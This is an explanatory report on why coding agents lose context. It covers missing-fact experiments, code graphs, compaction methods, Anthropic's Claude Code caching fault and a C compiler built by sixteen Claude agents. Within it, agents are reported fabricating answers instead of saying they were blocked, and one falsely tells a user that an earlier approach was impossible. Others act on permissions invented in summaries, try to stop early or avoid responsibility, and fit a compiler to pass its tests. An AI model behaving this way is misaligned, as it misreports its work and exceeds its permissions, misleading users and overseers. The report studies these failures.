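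To measure the effect of each missing fact, the researchers built tasks from eight independent groups of three Python files. The files in each group depended on one random number, and four tests checked each group. The median trial lost exactly four tests for every number the researchers removed:

| Numbers removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

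More effort didn't make up for missing facts. Four Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex CLI passed every test when they had all eight numbers, about half the tests when four numbers were missing, and none when all eight were missing. Claude Haiku used 5.7 million input tokens to pass every test, while Claude Opus used 459,000.

The straight line in the table is largely a result of the experiment's design. Nobody can guess a random number, and the groups didn't depend on one another, so a fault in one couldn't spread. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, where later work built on earlier code, an unnoticed mistake did make the next request more likely to fail. Beyond that, the experiment showed that agents finished the rest of the work normally when some of it was impossible.

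### Invented facts and outdated rules

When all eight numbers were missing, some agents reported that they were blocked and others carried on.

| Model and harness | Trials | Reported being blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 6 | 0 |

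GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 produced wrong code every time. Haiku created the missing file with invented contents in three of eight trials. The samples are small, but the difference between Opus and GPT-5 is too large to be due to chance. It matters because users can explain how the accounts record refunds if the agent says it can't find out, but they may not notice an invented answer until the accounts are wrong.

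Agents also tried to read the missing files more often as the researchers removed more of them. Heavy reading can therefore mean that an agent lacks information, which is another reason to be careful about attributing exploration drift to poor organization.

An agent can have every fact available and still make a bad edit, because two sources can disagree. In another experiment, a written coding standard contradicted the working code on points such as whether to keep money in whole cents. Agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, so they always made the better choice when it was correct and never did when it was outdated. With no standard, they made the better choice 33% of the time by following the example of the code. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a team should delete an outdated conventions file if it can't correct it. However, the tasks apparently told agents to reread the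 standard, so some of this was obedience. An agent that came across an old document by itself might trust it less.

Coherence debt is harder to measure in real projects, where nobody can list every fact an edit requires. The researchers instead measured the share of files connected by imports that the agent had recently read. Across 122 runs on SWE-bench Verified, this score predicted success no better than chance. The models may have known those projects from training, or imports may be a poor guide to which facts matter. In the artificial tasks, where the researchers knew all the links, imports captured only 40% of them.

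### Code that agents open and leave out

Opening a file doesn't guarantee that its contents affect the edit. *CONTEXTBENCH* measures part of this gap. Before an agent submits its patch, it must list the code it used to write it. The benchmark then compares this list with the relevant code that the agent opened during the run:

$$\text{Drop}=1-\frac{\text{relevant code the agent listed}}{\text{relevant code the agent opened}}$$

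If an agent opened ten relevant functions and listed eight, its drop is 20%. The average drop was 17.9% for GPT-5, 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.5% for Devstral 2. Gemini and Devstral also solved the fewest tasks. An agent's list is weak evidence of what influenced its patch, because the agent may forget to list a function that helped or list one that didn't. The figures show that agents leave relevant code out of their accounts of their work, but these figures probably overstate how much code the agents ignore.

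One of the benchmark's case studies shows more directly how an agent can fail to connect facts. Django supports several databases, and a time zone setting had no effect on some of them. An agent in OpenHands searched for a function that only the MySQL code uses, which led it to the MySQL files. It had already seen the folders for SQLite and Oracle in a directory listing. It even reproduced the bug in SQLite because it couldn't run MySQL, but it fixed only the MySQL code.

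This is a clear example of narrowed focus. The agent had direct evidence from its own test that the bug affected another database, so a longer memory would not have helped. An instruction to check every database that shares the setting might have helped.

In another case, an agent working on requests, a Python library, read how a special dictionary stores and retrieves items, but not how the program creates one. It passed the wrong kind of data when creating the dictionary and broke 26 tests. The agent had already read part of the class that contained the missing fact, so counting the files it opened would not have revealed the gap.

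### Fresh copies and maps of the code

The prompt can also contain an outdated version of a fact. CORVUS, the tool that keeps file copies current, cut repeated file reads by 22% to 86%. On PolyBench, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's average cost per task from $5.27 to $2.62. Solve rates barely changed, perhaps partly because CORVUS refreshes only files the agent has already asked for. It would keep the shop's order-total function current but would not add the three callers to the prompt.

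A code graph addresses that gap. A program reads the whole project and records which functions call which others, so the agent can look up the links instead of guessing search terms. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses CodeGraph, which can list a function's callers, the code that a change would affect and the tests that cover a file. One query about the order total would return the checkout, the renewals and the telephone orders. *TDAD* (2026) applies the same idea to testing by giving the agent a map of which tests to run before it submits a change.

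These maps help most when the link between two files doesn't show up in their wording. In *CodeCompass* (2026), agents with a graph tool averaged a coverage score of 99.4% on tasks with hidden dependencies, compared with 76.2% without it and 78.2% with keyword search. On tasks where the description shared words with the relevant code, keyword search already scored 100%. Agents used the graph tool in only 42% of all trials, and whether they did depended heavily on how the prompt described it.

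Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents*, tested newer models on 100 real changes to DragonFly, a database written in C++, and React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. They removed file names from the task descriptions and asked each model which files the developers had changed. Models worked with no map, with a flat graph of functions and calls, or with a two-level map of packages and the modules inside them. F1 combines precision and recall into one score:

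| Model | Map | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 0.431 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| | Flat | 0.413 | 0.400 | 0.365 |
| | Two-level | 0.479 | 0.429 | 0.416 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | 0.345 | 0.533 | 0.393 |
| | Flat | 0.447 | 0.452 | 0.407 |
| | Two-level | 0.520 | 0.462 | 0.446 |

The two-level map raised F1 for all six models in the study. The flat graph did worse partly because React's files share functions in ways the graph builder couldn't trace, so it found only three calls between files in the entire project. An agent that trusted such a graph might conclude that a function had no callers in other files and was safe to change.

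Despite the overall improvement, GPT-6.1 Sol found fewer of the right files with the two-level map, though it also named fewer wrong ones. The missed files could matter more for an agent that must not overlook a caller. Sun and colleagues measured how well models found files, not whether agents then solved the tasks. The models without a map had only the list of files to go on, so a coding agent that can search inside files would probably gain less from a map.

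*Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026) reports that agents with a map of a project's structure made fewer mistakes about what its components were. Their remaining mistakes were more often failures of reasoning, such as overlooking a component that depended on the one in question even though the map showed the link. In a few runs, the map made the answers worse.

### Whether distance matters

Mohammadi and colleagues also placed a required number in the prompt, followed by irrelevant text and then the instruction that used the number. Claude Sonnet solved all 24 tasks at every distance up to 128,000 characters, and two small open models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved all of their tasks up to 200,000. The researchers conclude that models use a fact as well when it is far from the edit as when it is next to it.

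The total length of an input can lower accuracy even when the distance to the relevant text does not. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025) reports accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, across five models and tasks in mathematics, question answering and coding. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the relevant text came immediately before the question. The distance was then close to zero, so the harm must have come from the total length.

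That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the irrelevant text in Mohammadi and colleagues' test also increased the total length and did no harm. The difficulty of the tasks probably explains most of the difference. Looking up a number and using it is much easier than solving a mathematics problem, and a small loss of ability can't show when every score is 100%. Better models are a less likely explanation, since DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small model from 2024, also scored 100%. In a harder version that required arithmetic, Qwen succeeded only 8% to 19% of the time, with no steady decline as distance increased. Those scores had little room to fall, so this isn't strong evidence either way. The inputs were also fairly short. At four characters per token, 200,000 characters are about 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of a million-token window.

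In a longer test, closer to a real session, an agent read sixteen coding rules once and then did up to 96 unrelated tasks, accumulating about 140,000 tokens. In all seven trials it followed every rule to the end without rereading them. This is good evidence that an agent can keep following simple rules over a fairly long session, but a program could check each of these rules from the form of the code alone.

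On real coding tasks, the position of files in the prompt seems to affect how many steps an agent takes more than whether it succeeds. Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 tasks each way, with the current file copies either near the start of the prompt or at the end. The agent averaged 35.5 steps and solved 34.2% of the tasks with the files near the start, compared with 29.8 steps and 34.9% with them at the end.

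Extra text may also do more harm when an agent can't avoid reading it. In small trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, irrelevant documents that agents could skip did no visible harm. When the researchers put irrelevant code inside the files that agents had to edit, Claude succeeded in one of six runs and Codex in two of six, compared with two of three for each in the uncluttered project. There were too few runs to rely on these results.

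In all of these distance tests, the required fact stayed in the prompt. They therefore provide no evidence about what happens after compaction.

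## Claude Code sessions that lost their earlier reasoning

A harness can also delete information that the agent already had. In March and April 2026, Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour kept losing the model's earlier reasoning, although the files it had read and the edits it had made stayed in the history. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported complaints from heavy users that Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took bad shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced such complaints to three separate product changes, only one of which deleted earlier reasoning.

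### One deletion that kept repeating

Claude reasons in text before it acts, and Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the history so that the reasons for earlier edits stay available to the model. Anthropic also caches recent prompts. Each prompt begins with a copy of the previous one, so the next call can reuse the stored work and costs less. After a long break, the cache entry is gone and the next call must reprocess the whole history. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, where a user returns to a 900,000-token session and a single message uses a significant part of their usage limit.

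On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to make that call smaller. The harness would delete the old reasoning once and then let new reasoning build up as usual. What happened instead was this:

1. The session passed an hour without activity, and the harness turned on a setting that keeps only the latest block of reasoning.
2. The user came back, and the next request left out the older reasoning, as planned.
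3. The setting stayed on, so every later request also dropped everything except the latest block.
4. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work.

Suppose the shop agent returns from a long break to add refunds. It reads the accounts module, works out that refunds must be negative there, and edits a file to add the minus sign. A few steps later, the history still contains the module and the edit but not the reason for the sign. The agent might reread the module to work out the reason again, or decide the sign is a mistake and remove it.

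Anthropic says users experienced this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped new prompts from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. The fault affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused trouble only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short tests missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the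 other repositories it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic published no figures on how much worse the affected sessions were, so the postmortem explains well how an agent can lose its reasons for what it has done but doesn't show how many failures this caused. Even the intended design would have deleted the reasoning from before the break.

### The other two changes

From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code's default reasoning effort was medium instead of high. Anthropic lowered it because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster responses. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. The change made the model think less at each step but did not remove any earlier reasoning.

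From April 16 to April 20, the model had instructions to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 in its final reply. Anthropic had tested this for several weeks and found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The caching fault was fixed before these instructions took effect.

### Reads per edit in 6,852 sessions

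Stella Laurenzo filed GitHub issue 42796 while the caching fault was still active. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked her to the account that filed it. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the issue to April 2 and gives its title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates".

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is the original analysis. It covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from benvanik's own work between January 30 and April 1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text, analysing its own logs.

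The agent read 6.6 files per edit up to February 12, 2.8 from then until March 7, and 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. Edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2% of all edits to 33.7%. A broader ratio of research actions to changes fell by about as much, so the agent had not simply replaced reading with searching. These are among the few direct measurements of narrowing focus in real work. The weekly figures show when it happened:

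| Week starting | Files read per edit | Change to Claude Code that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 (from January 30) | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Model decides how long to reason (February 9) |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Medium effort by default (March 4) |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Caching fault begins (March 26) |
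| March 30 (to April 1) | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall in the ratio came before any of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem, although InfoQ writes that the reported symptoms "align closely" with them. The ratio was already down to 2.8 two weeks before Anthropic lowered the effort setting, so that change could explain only the later decline from about 3 to about 2. The caching fault began three days after the period with the headline figure of 2.0 ended, so it can't explain that figure. The limit on text came after the logs stopped.

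The analysis blamed a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower effort setting and to "adaptive thinking", introduced with Opus 4.6 on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Adaptive thinking fits the dates best, but the developer has said that the shallow reasoning persisted for a month with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off. If so, neither setting explains the March figures.

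Any trace of the caching fault in these logs would be in the last few days. The developer interrupted the agent 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls from March 8 to March 23, and 11.4 times in the final period, which began on March 24. The agent also reversed itself more often in its output ("oh wait", "actually"), rising from 21.0 to 26.6 times per 1,000 calls. One would expect both changes from an agent that keeps forgetting its reasons. But both rates had been rising since February, and the analysis doesn't separate sessions that had been idle for an hour from those that hadn't.

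One developer's logs can't establish the cause, mainly because the work changed along with the software. The developer went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in March. About a quarter of March's requests came from subagents, which an agent launches to do research or reviews, so another agent may have read some files that looked unread. New projects may also need less reading per edit than old ones.

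The baseline also rests on little data. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, and the published percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the early period, compared with about 14,900 in the period from March 8. A script counted 173 attempts by the agent to stop early or avoid responsibility after March 8 and none before, but the developer wrote it in response to such incidents, so it could not have caught any that happened before it existed.

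### Testing the harness with the model held fixed

Running the same model on the same tasks with the old and new versions of a harness can show whether an update caused a decline. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 35 releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice with each release.

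The solve rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend from the oldest release to the newest. Chance alone would produce a spread of about ten points among 35 releases, judging by how often the two runs of a task agreed. Token use showed a clearer trend, rising from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. One release increased token use by 52% in a day without solving any more tasks, and every change in that release had passed the project's automated checks.

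Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that changes to context management, the part of a harness that controls what history the model sees, were among those most often associated with lower quality. These are correlations across a small number of releases, and the researchers could measure cost best. In one case, fixing a broken compaction feature cut token use by 26% and left the solve rate about the same. Still, the study supports the main lesson of Anthropic's postmortem, that an agent can change a good deal while its model stays the same and every ordinary test passes.

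### Choosing when to compact

Harnesses also delete history deliberately. Most compact a session when it nears the limit of the context window or passes a fixed number of tokens or turns, and some let the user start compaction with a command. None of these triggers depends on what the agent is doing. Some harnesses let the agent search the old history, but the agent first has to detect that something is missing.

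*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* describes a search agent that lost four verified facts while trying to identify a mushroom. It needed to connect the genus *Agaricus*, the citation "Bon 1983", the 1981 film *Clash of the Titans* and the effects artist Ray Harryhausen, which together lead to the Medusa mushroom. The harness summarised the history after every two searches, even if the agent was still checking a fact, and the agent eventually guessed "morel mushroom". An agent whose history was not summarised used up its budget and gave no answer.

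Li and colleagues then used a method called SelfCompact, which lets the model help decide when to summarise. At regular intervals, the harness gives it a checklist. The model may summarise if it has finished a subtask or is close to an answer, but not if it is stuck or partway through a line of reasoning, and it must quote evidence from its own history. With SelfCompact, the agent summarised after each verified fact and got the mushroom right.

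They compared five ways of handling the history on three sets of search questions:

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Delete the whole history | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Summarise at a fixed threshold | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Summarise when the checklist allows | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

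Better timing added about 4.5 to 5 points over summaries at a fixed threshold. The checklist was essential. Without it, GLM-4.7-Flash could summarise at any point but scored 41.0%, no better than with the fixed threshold. SelfCompact cost about half as much per question as no compaction, but it was cheaper than fixed-threshold summaries only with MiMo, by a cent.

Even deleting the whole history worked better than keeping it, partly because an agent without compaction has to stop when its window is full. Keeping only the three most recent turns worked as well as a summary and needs no extra call to the model. In Mittal's puzzles, by contrast, models declined faster when they had only recent history and a record of the current state. This may be because a search agent can look up lost information again, whereas an error in a puzzle's account balance persists.

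### Whether summaries are worth their cost

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) raises the main doubt about using summaries in coding agents. It compared model-written summaries with observation masking, a simpler method that leaves out old tool output, such as file contents and test logs. Masking cost half as much as keeping the full history, and it solved as many tasks as summaries did, sometimes slightly more. A hybrid of the two methods cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

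Masking deletes old output but keeps the agent's account of what it was doing, while the caching fault deleted the agent's reasoning and kept the output. An agent can usually get output back by opening the file or running the test again, which may be why masking does so little harm. It can't rerun a command to find out why it chose one design over another.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a summary preserves. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run of each partway through, and had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the successful run had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of them.

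The 96 coding tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, went better, at about 74%. They also show when a summary helps:

| Where the run stopped | Start again from the original code, no history | Continue from the edited code, no history | Continue from the edited code, with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

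A quarter of the way through, a summary didn't help. Later it added about 14 points, probably because the agent had made decisions and ruled out alternatives that the code doesn't record. Even without a summary, the edited files preserved a lot of progress. In the search tasks, where almost everything the agent has learned is in its history, summaries helped at every stage, but the success rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6% as the history to compress grew.

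These figures probably overstate the harm. Even an agent with its complete history might need a few more actions than the successful run took, and would then count as a failure. The coding histories were also very short, averaging 2,300 tokens at the 25% point. The models had to cut them to around 230 tokens, but no ordinary harness would compact a session that short.

Chen and colleagues found that summaries led to failure in two ways. If a summary left out progress, the agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of actions. If a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, or dropped established progress, the agent was more likely to stop too early. Suppose the shop agent has checked two of the three callers when compaction begins. If the summary omits both checks, the agent starts over and wastes time. If it reads "callers use cents", the agent may skip the telephone orders, which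 is more dangerous because nothing in the new history indicates that a check remains.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) sampled 24 possible next actions from the same point in a run with different versions of the history. Even recent interactions affected the next action less when they were summarized than when they were kept word for word. The experiments could not fully distinguish between information that was missing, distorted, or available to the agent but poorly used.

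### A decision that existed only in the reasoning

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the caching fault's effects. It examines a session in which a user asked Qwen3.8-27B to fix unwanted line breaks and spaces in text copied from a terminal. The user wanted the fix to be an ordinary extension to Pi, a coding agent. The model found a way to do this and chose it, but stated that decision only in its reasoning. After the harness compacted the session, the model built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

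Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from just before compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. Pi's standard method asks the model for a summary but doesn't show it the earlier reasoning. A popular extension, pi-vcc, keeps a digest of the record. The researchers' own method, TC, keeps every user message and everything the agent wrote to the user, reduces each tool call to a short label, and tells the agent what kinds of content are missing. The agent kept to its decision about twice as often with TC as with either of the others. With compaction switched off, it did so in all 15 runs.

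TC also deletes the reasoning from the prompt, though the agent can search for it in the saved session. When the researchers blocked access to the reasoning, TC still did significantly better. The agent's ordinary messages and actions apparently contained enough of the decision for it to recognise what it had intended. The researchers found the same advantage with GPT-6.1 Terra. These results come from a single session, and the researchers designed TC themselves, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other work. But they do suggest that the 25-word limit has a drawback Anthropic's evaluation might not capture, which is that short messages leave the agent with less information once its reasoning is gone.

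Compaction can also lose standing instructions. Woolford and Suzuki cite studies in which it dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, far more often than descriptions of what to build. In the shop, a summary could describe the refund feature perfectly but omit "never change the payment code without asking." In other studies, the agent's summaries contained permissions that nobody had given, and some agents acted on them.

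### Keeping a separate record

A harness can also keep notes outside the conversation, where compaction doesn't rewrite them. Ledger, the program that records what an agent has read, changed and tried, does this without any extra calls to the model. Wang and colleagues report that it gained 5 to 8 points in a simple harness, and that it raised the solve rate of OpenAI's Codex by 3.4 points and cut its cost by 24.4%. SWE-Pruner, which shortens the history by selecting relevant lines, gained 1.2 to 1.4 points in the same simple harness, although with different models.

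When the researchers tested Ledger's parts separately, most of the gain in solved tasks came from checking each command before it ran, which let Ledger return an earlier result or warn about a repeated test. Showing the model a status summary mainly saved money. An agent may therefore benefit more from a harness that acts on its records than from more text to read.

Ledger records only what a program can work out from the agent's actions. Its records could show the shop agent that it had changed the refund function and already read the accounts module, but not why it had added the minus sign. To preserve its reasons, the agent has to write them somewhere that will outlast the conversation, such as a code comment or a progress file.

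## A C compiler written by sixteen agents

In early 2026, nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions depended on records of this kind. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents together write a compiler that translates C, the language most of Linux is written in, into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote it from scratch in Rust, without internet access.

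Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents took in 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

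The project would not have fit in a single session. At ten tokens a line, the finished compiler alone would fill a million-token context window, and the agents wrote about 140 times that much text while building it.

### Memory outside the sessions

Carlini's harness is a short loop that starts a Claude Code session, waits for it to end and starts another with the same prompt. The prompt describes the goal and tells the agent to split the work into small pieces, keep track of what it is doing and decide what to do next. Every session starts in a fresh container and knows nothing of the earlier ones. No agent directs the others, and they have no way to send each other messages. Everything they share is in the project's files:

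- Version control holds the current code. Each agent works on its own copy, merges in the other agents' changes and uploads the result.
- Task locks record who is doing what. An agent that wants to work on "if" statements first uploads a small text file named after that task. If another agent tries to claim the same task, the version control system forces it to pick a different one.
- Progress files and READMEs describe the state of the work. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of approaches that had failed.
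- Tests record what has to keep working.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback for the agents. He writes that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents solve the wrong problem. He also designed the test output to suit the agents' limited context windows. A test run printed a few lines at most and wrote the details to a log file, with each error and its cause on one line so that an agent could find them with a text search.

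Agents would also spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could recognise its own regressions. If the samples were independent, sixteen samples of 10% would together cover about 81% of the tests ($1-0.9^{16}$).

### The same bug sixteen times

This arrangement worked well while hundreds of tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

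Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel and got stuck. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one. The locks probably couldn't help because agents can use them to divide work only if they can name the parts, and they can't tell from a kernel failing to start how many bugs there are or where they are.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler that already builds Linux correctly, as an oracle, which in software testing is any means of determining whether a program's output is right. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.

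An agent might compile 64 of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel starts, those 64 files were compiled correctly. If it doesn't, at least one of them wasn't. The agent then gives 32 of them back to GCC and tries again, and if only one file is bad, six rounds of this will find it. Another agent starts with a different 64 files and will probably find a different bug.

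Some pairs of files failed only when Claude's compiler had produced both, so the agents also had to search for these pairs. For instance, one file might pass on a number with stray digits at the front, and the other might fail to clear them. If GCC had compiled either file, its code could make up for the mistake in the other.

GCC therefore provided both a check on the result and correct versions of the parts of the system that the agents weren't working on, so an agent could fix one file without understanding the rest. Few projects have such a substitute, because most new programs aren't meant to do the same job as an existing one.

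The stall is one example of a wider problem with parallel agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add one feature to the same project. The two features were compatible but tended to touch the same code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. The agents could message each other, but this only reduced conflicts between their edits and didn't raise their success rate. They broke promises, duplicated work after warnings and overwrote changes that they expected to merge cleanly.

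Those models are old now, and the benchmark combined the two agents' work only after both had finished. Carlini's agents merged after every task and could test the combined code, so they didn't have to rely on what another agent had promised to do.

### New features that broke old ones

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke working code when they added features. Carlini responded with continuous integration, a system that tests each change automatically, and with stricter rules to keep new changes from breaking existing code. He still listed the problem among the project's limits in his closing assessment: "New features and bugfixes frequently broke existing functionality." He tried hard to fix several of the remaining weaknesses but only partly succeeded.

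Carlini gives no counts of regressions from before or after the stricter tests, so it's unclear how much the tests helped. They may have let many regressions through, or they may have caught most of them and slowed progress because the system kept rejecting the agents' changes. Either way, these agents had an extensive set of earlier tests, which the agents in the chains of twenty requests lacked, and they still struggled to extend a large program without damaging it.

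The compiler could not produce small enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on an x86 processor, which runs in an old 16-bit mode. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for this stage, and the agents' version took more than 60, so the finished compiler uses GCC for it. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a program that can run, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration.

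### What compiler specialists found

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he found that the first major change laid out the basic architecture and that the agents kept it coherent across the parts of the compiler. He compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. This is good evidence that many short sessions can preserve a design.

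But the design was also familiar. Lattner points out that it closely follows LLVM and GCC and that both were in Claude's training data. Claude therefore began each new session with a fair idea of how a compiler's parts fit together, whatever the progress files contained. It wouldn't have that knowledge of a company's own billing system.

Lattner also found design choices that seemed meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and concluded that the compiler would not work well on code outside its test suite. John Regehr, whose research group builds tools that test compilers with random programs, checked a similar claim. A user had already reported that Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one of these tools, Csmith, and 5 of 101 from another, YARPGen. Mistranslations are dangerous because the compiler reports no error and the resulting program does the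 wrong thing.

Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen, reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked GPT-5.3-Codex to fix the fault. One fault involved unsigned integers, which are never negative. In 32 bits, `-8u` should be 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as −8. After eleven fixes, Regehr found no mistranslations in about 200,000 more programs from YARPGen and another 200,000 from Csmith.

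The formula Richter and Papadakis used for matching programs gives 95% confidence, after 200,000 clean results, that the compiler fails on less than 0.0015% of programs of that kind. This is evidence against the stronger form of Lattner's criticism. Regehr had thought the agents might have fitted the compiler so closely to its tests that nobody could repair it, but eleven small fixes were enough. However, the random programs use only part of C, and Regehr calls the bugs basic ones that a serious compiler would not contain.

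The largest gap, which neither tool checks for, was in rejecting invalid programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran the compiler on their own tests, 46 of single features and 299 that were mostly harder. It passed 97.8% of the first set and 83.3% of the second. Nearly all of the difference came from 61 programs with mistakes that a C compiler should reject. For example, Claude's compiler accepted a call that passed three values to a function with two parameters. The project's main test suite, GCC's "torture" suite, checks that valid programs run correctly, so it gave the agents no reason to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

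Zhao and colleagues count this gap as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. That label seems too strong for a feature the tests never required. They also describe the compiler as 186,000 lines written under continuous human supervision, which doesn't match Carlini's account.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* found the same weakness. It also found that the compiler contains code for a standard optimization, which avoids calculating the same expression twice, but in a few trials the optimization didn't happen. Tests that check only a program's output can't detect this, because the output is correct either way. The code is well organised, with 351 files in 32 directories. Each directory has a README, averaging 560 lines. The total of about 18,000 lines gives some idea of how much the agents had to write down for one another.

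### Attempts by later models

No later model appears to have repeated the whole project in public. The closest result is *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a small operating system along with the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. The project is smaller than Carlini's but more complete in one way, because the agent also had to produce the parts for which Carlini's team relied on GCC. The agent did this in a single session that lasted several days in July and that the harness compacted three times. The human wrote no code, and half of the 28 prompts were nudges such as "go" or "proceed".

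The boot loader, the system and its tools come to about 11,700 lines, and the compiler handles only a reduced form of C. At ten tokens a line, that would fill about 12% of a million-token window, so the agent could have reread everything after each compaction. The project shows that a single agent can keep the whole of a small system consistent, but it provides little evidence about systems too large to fit in any window.

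Kurtzer's *Ginux* describes a more ambitious system, a new kernel that runs some unmodified Linux programs. One continuous agent task produced it in eleven days, but a person set the architecture, the milestones and the tests for accepting each stage.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns part of Carlini's project into one of its 20 very long programming tasks, a C compiler in Rust with 896 tests against GCC. None of the 13 combinations of model and harness, which included Claude Opus 4.8, solved more than 30% of the tasks. But the conditions were much tighter than Carlini's. Each attempt had between two and ten hours and used 27 million tokens on average, about one eightieth of what the sixteen agents used.

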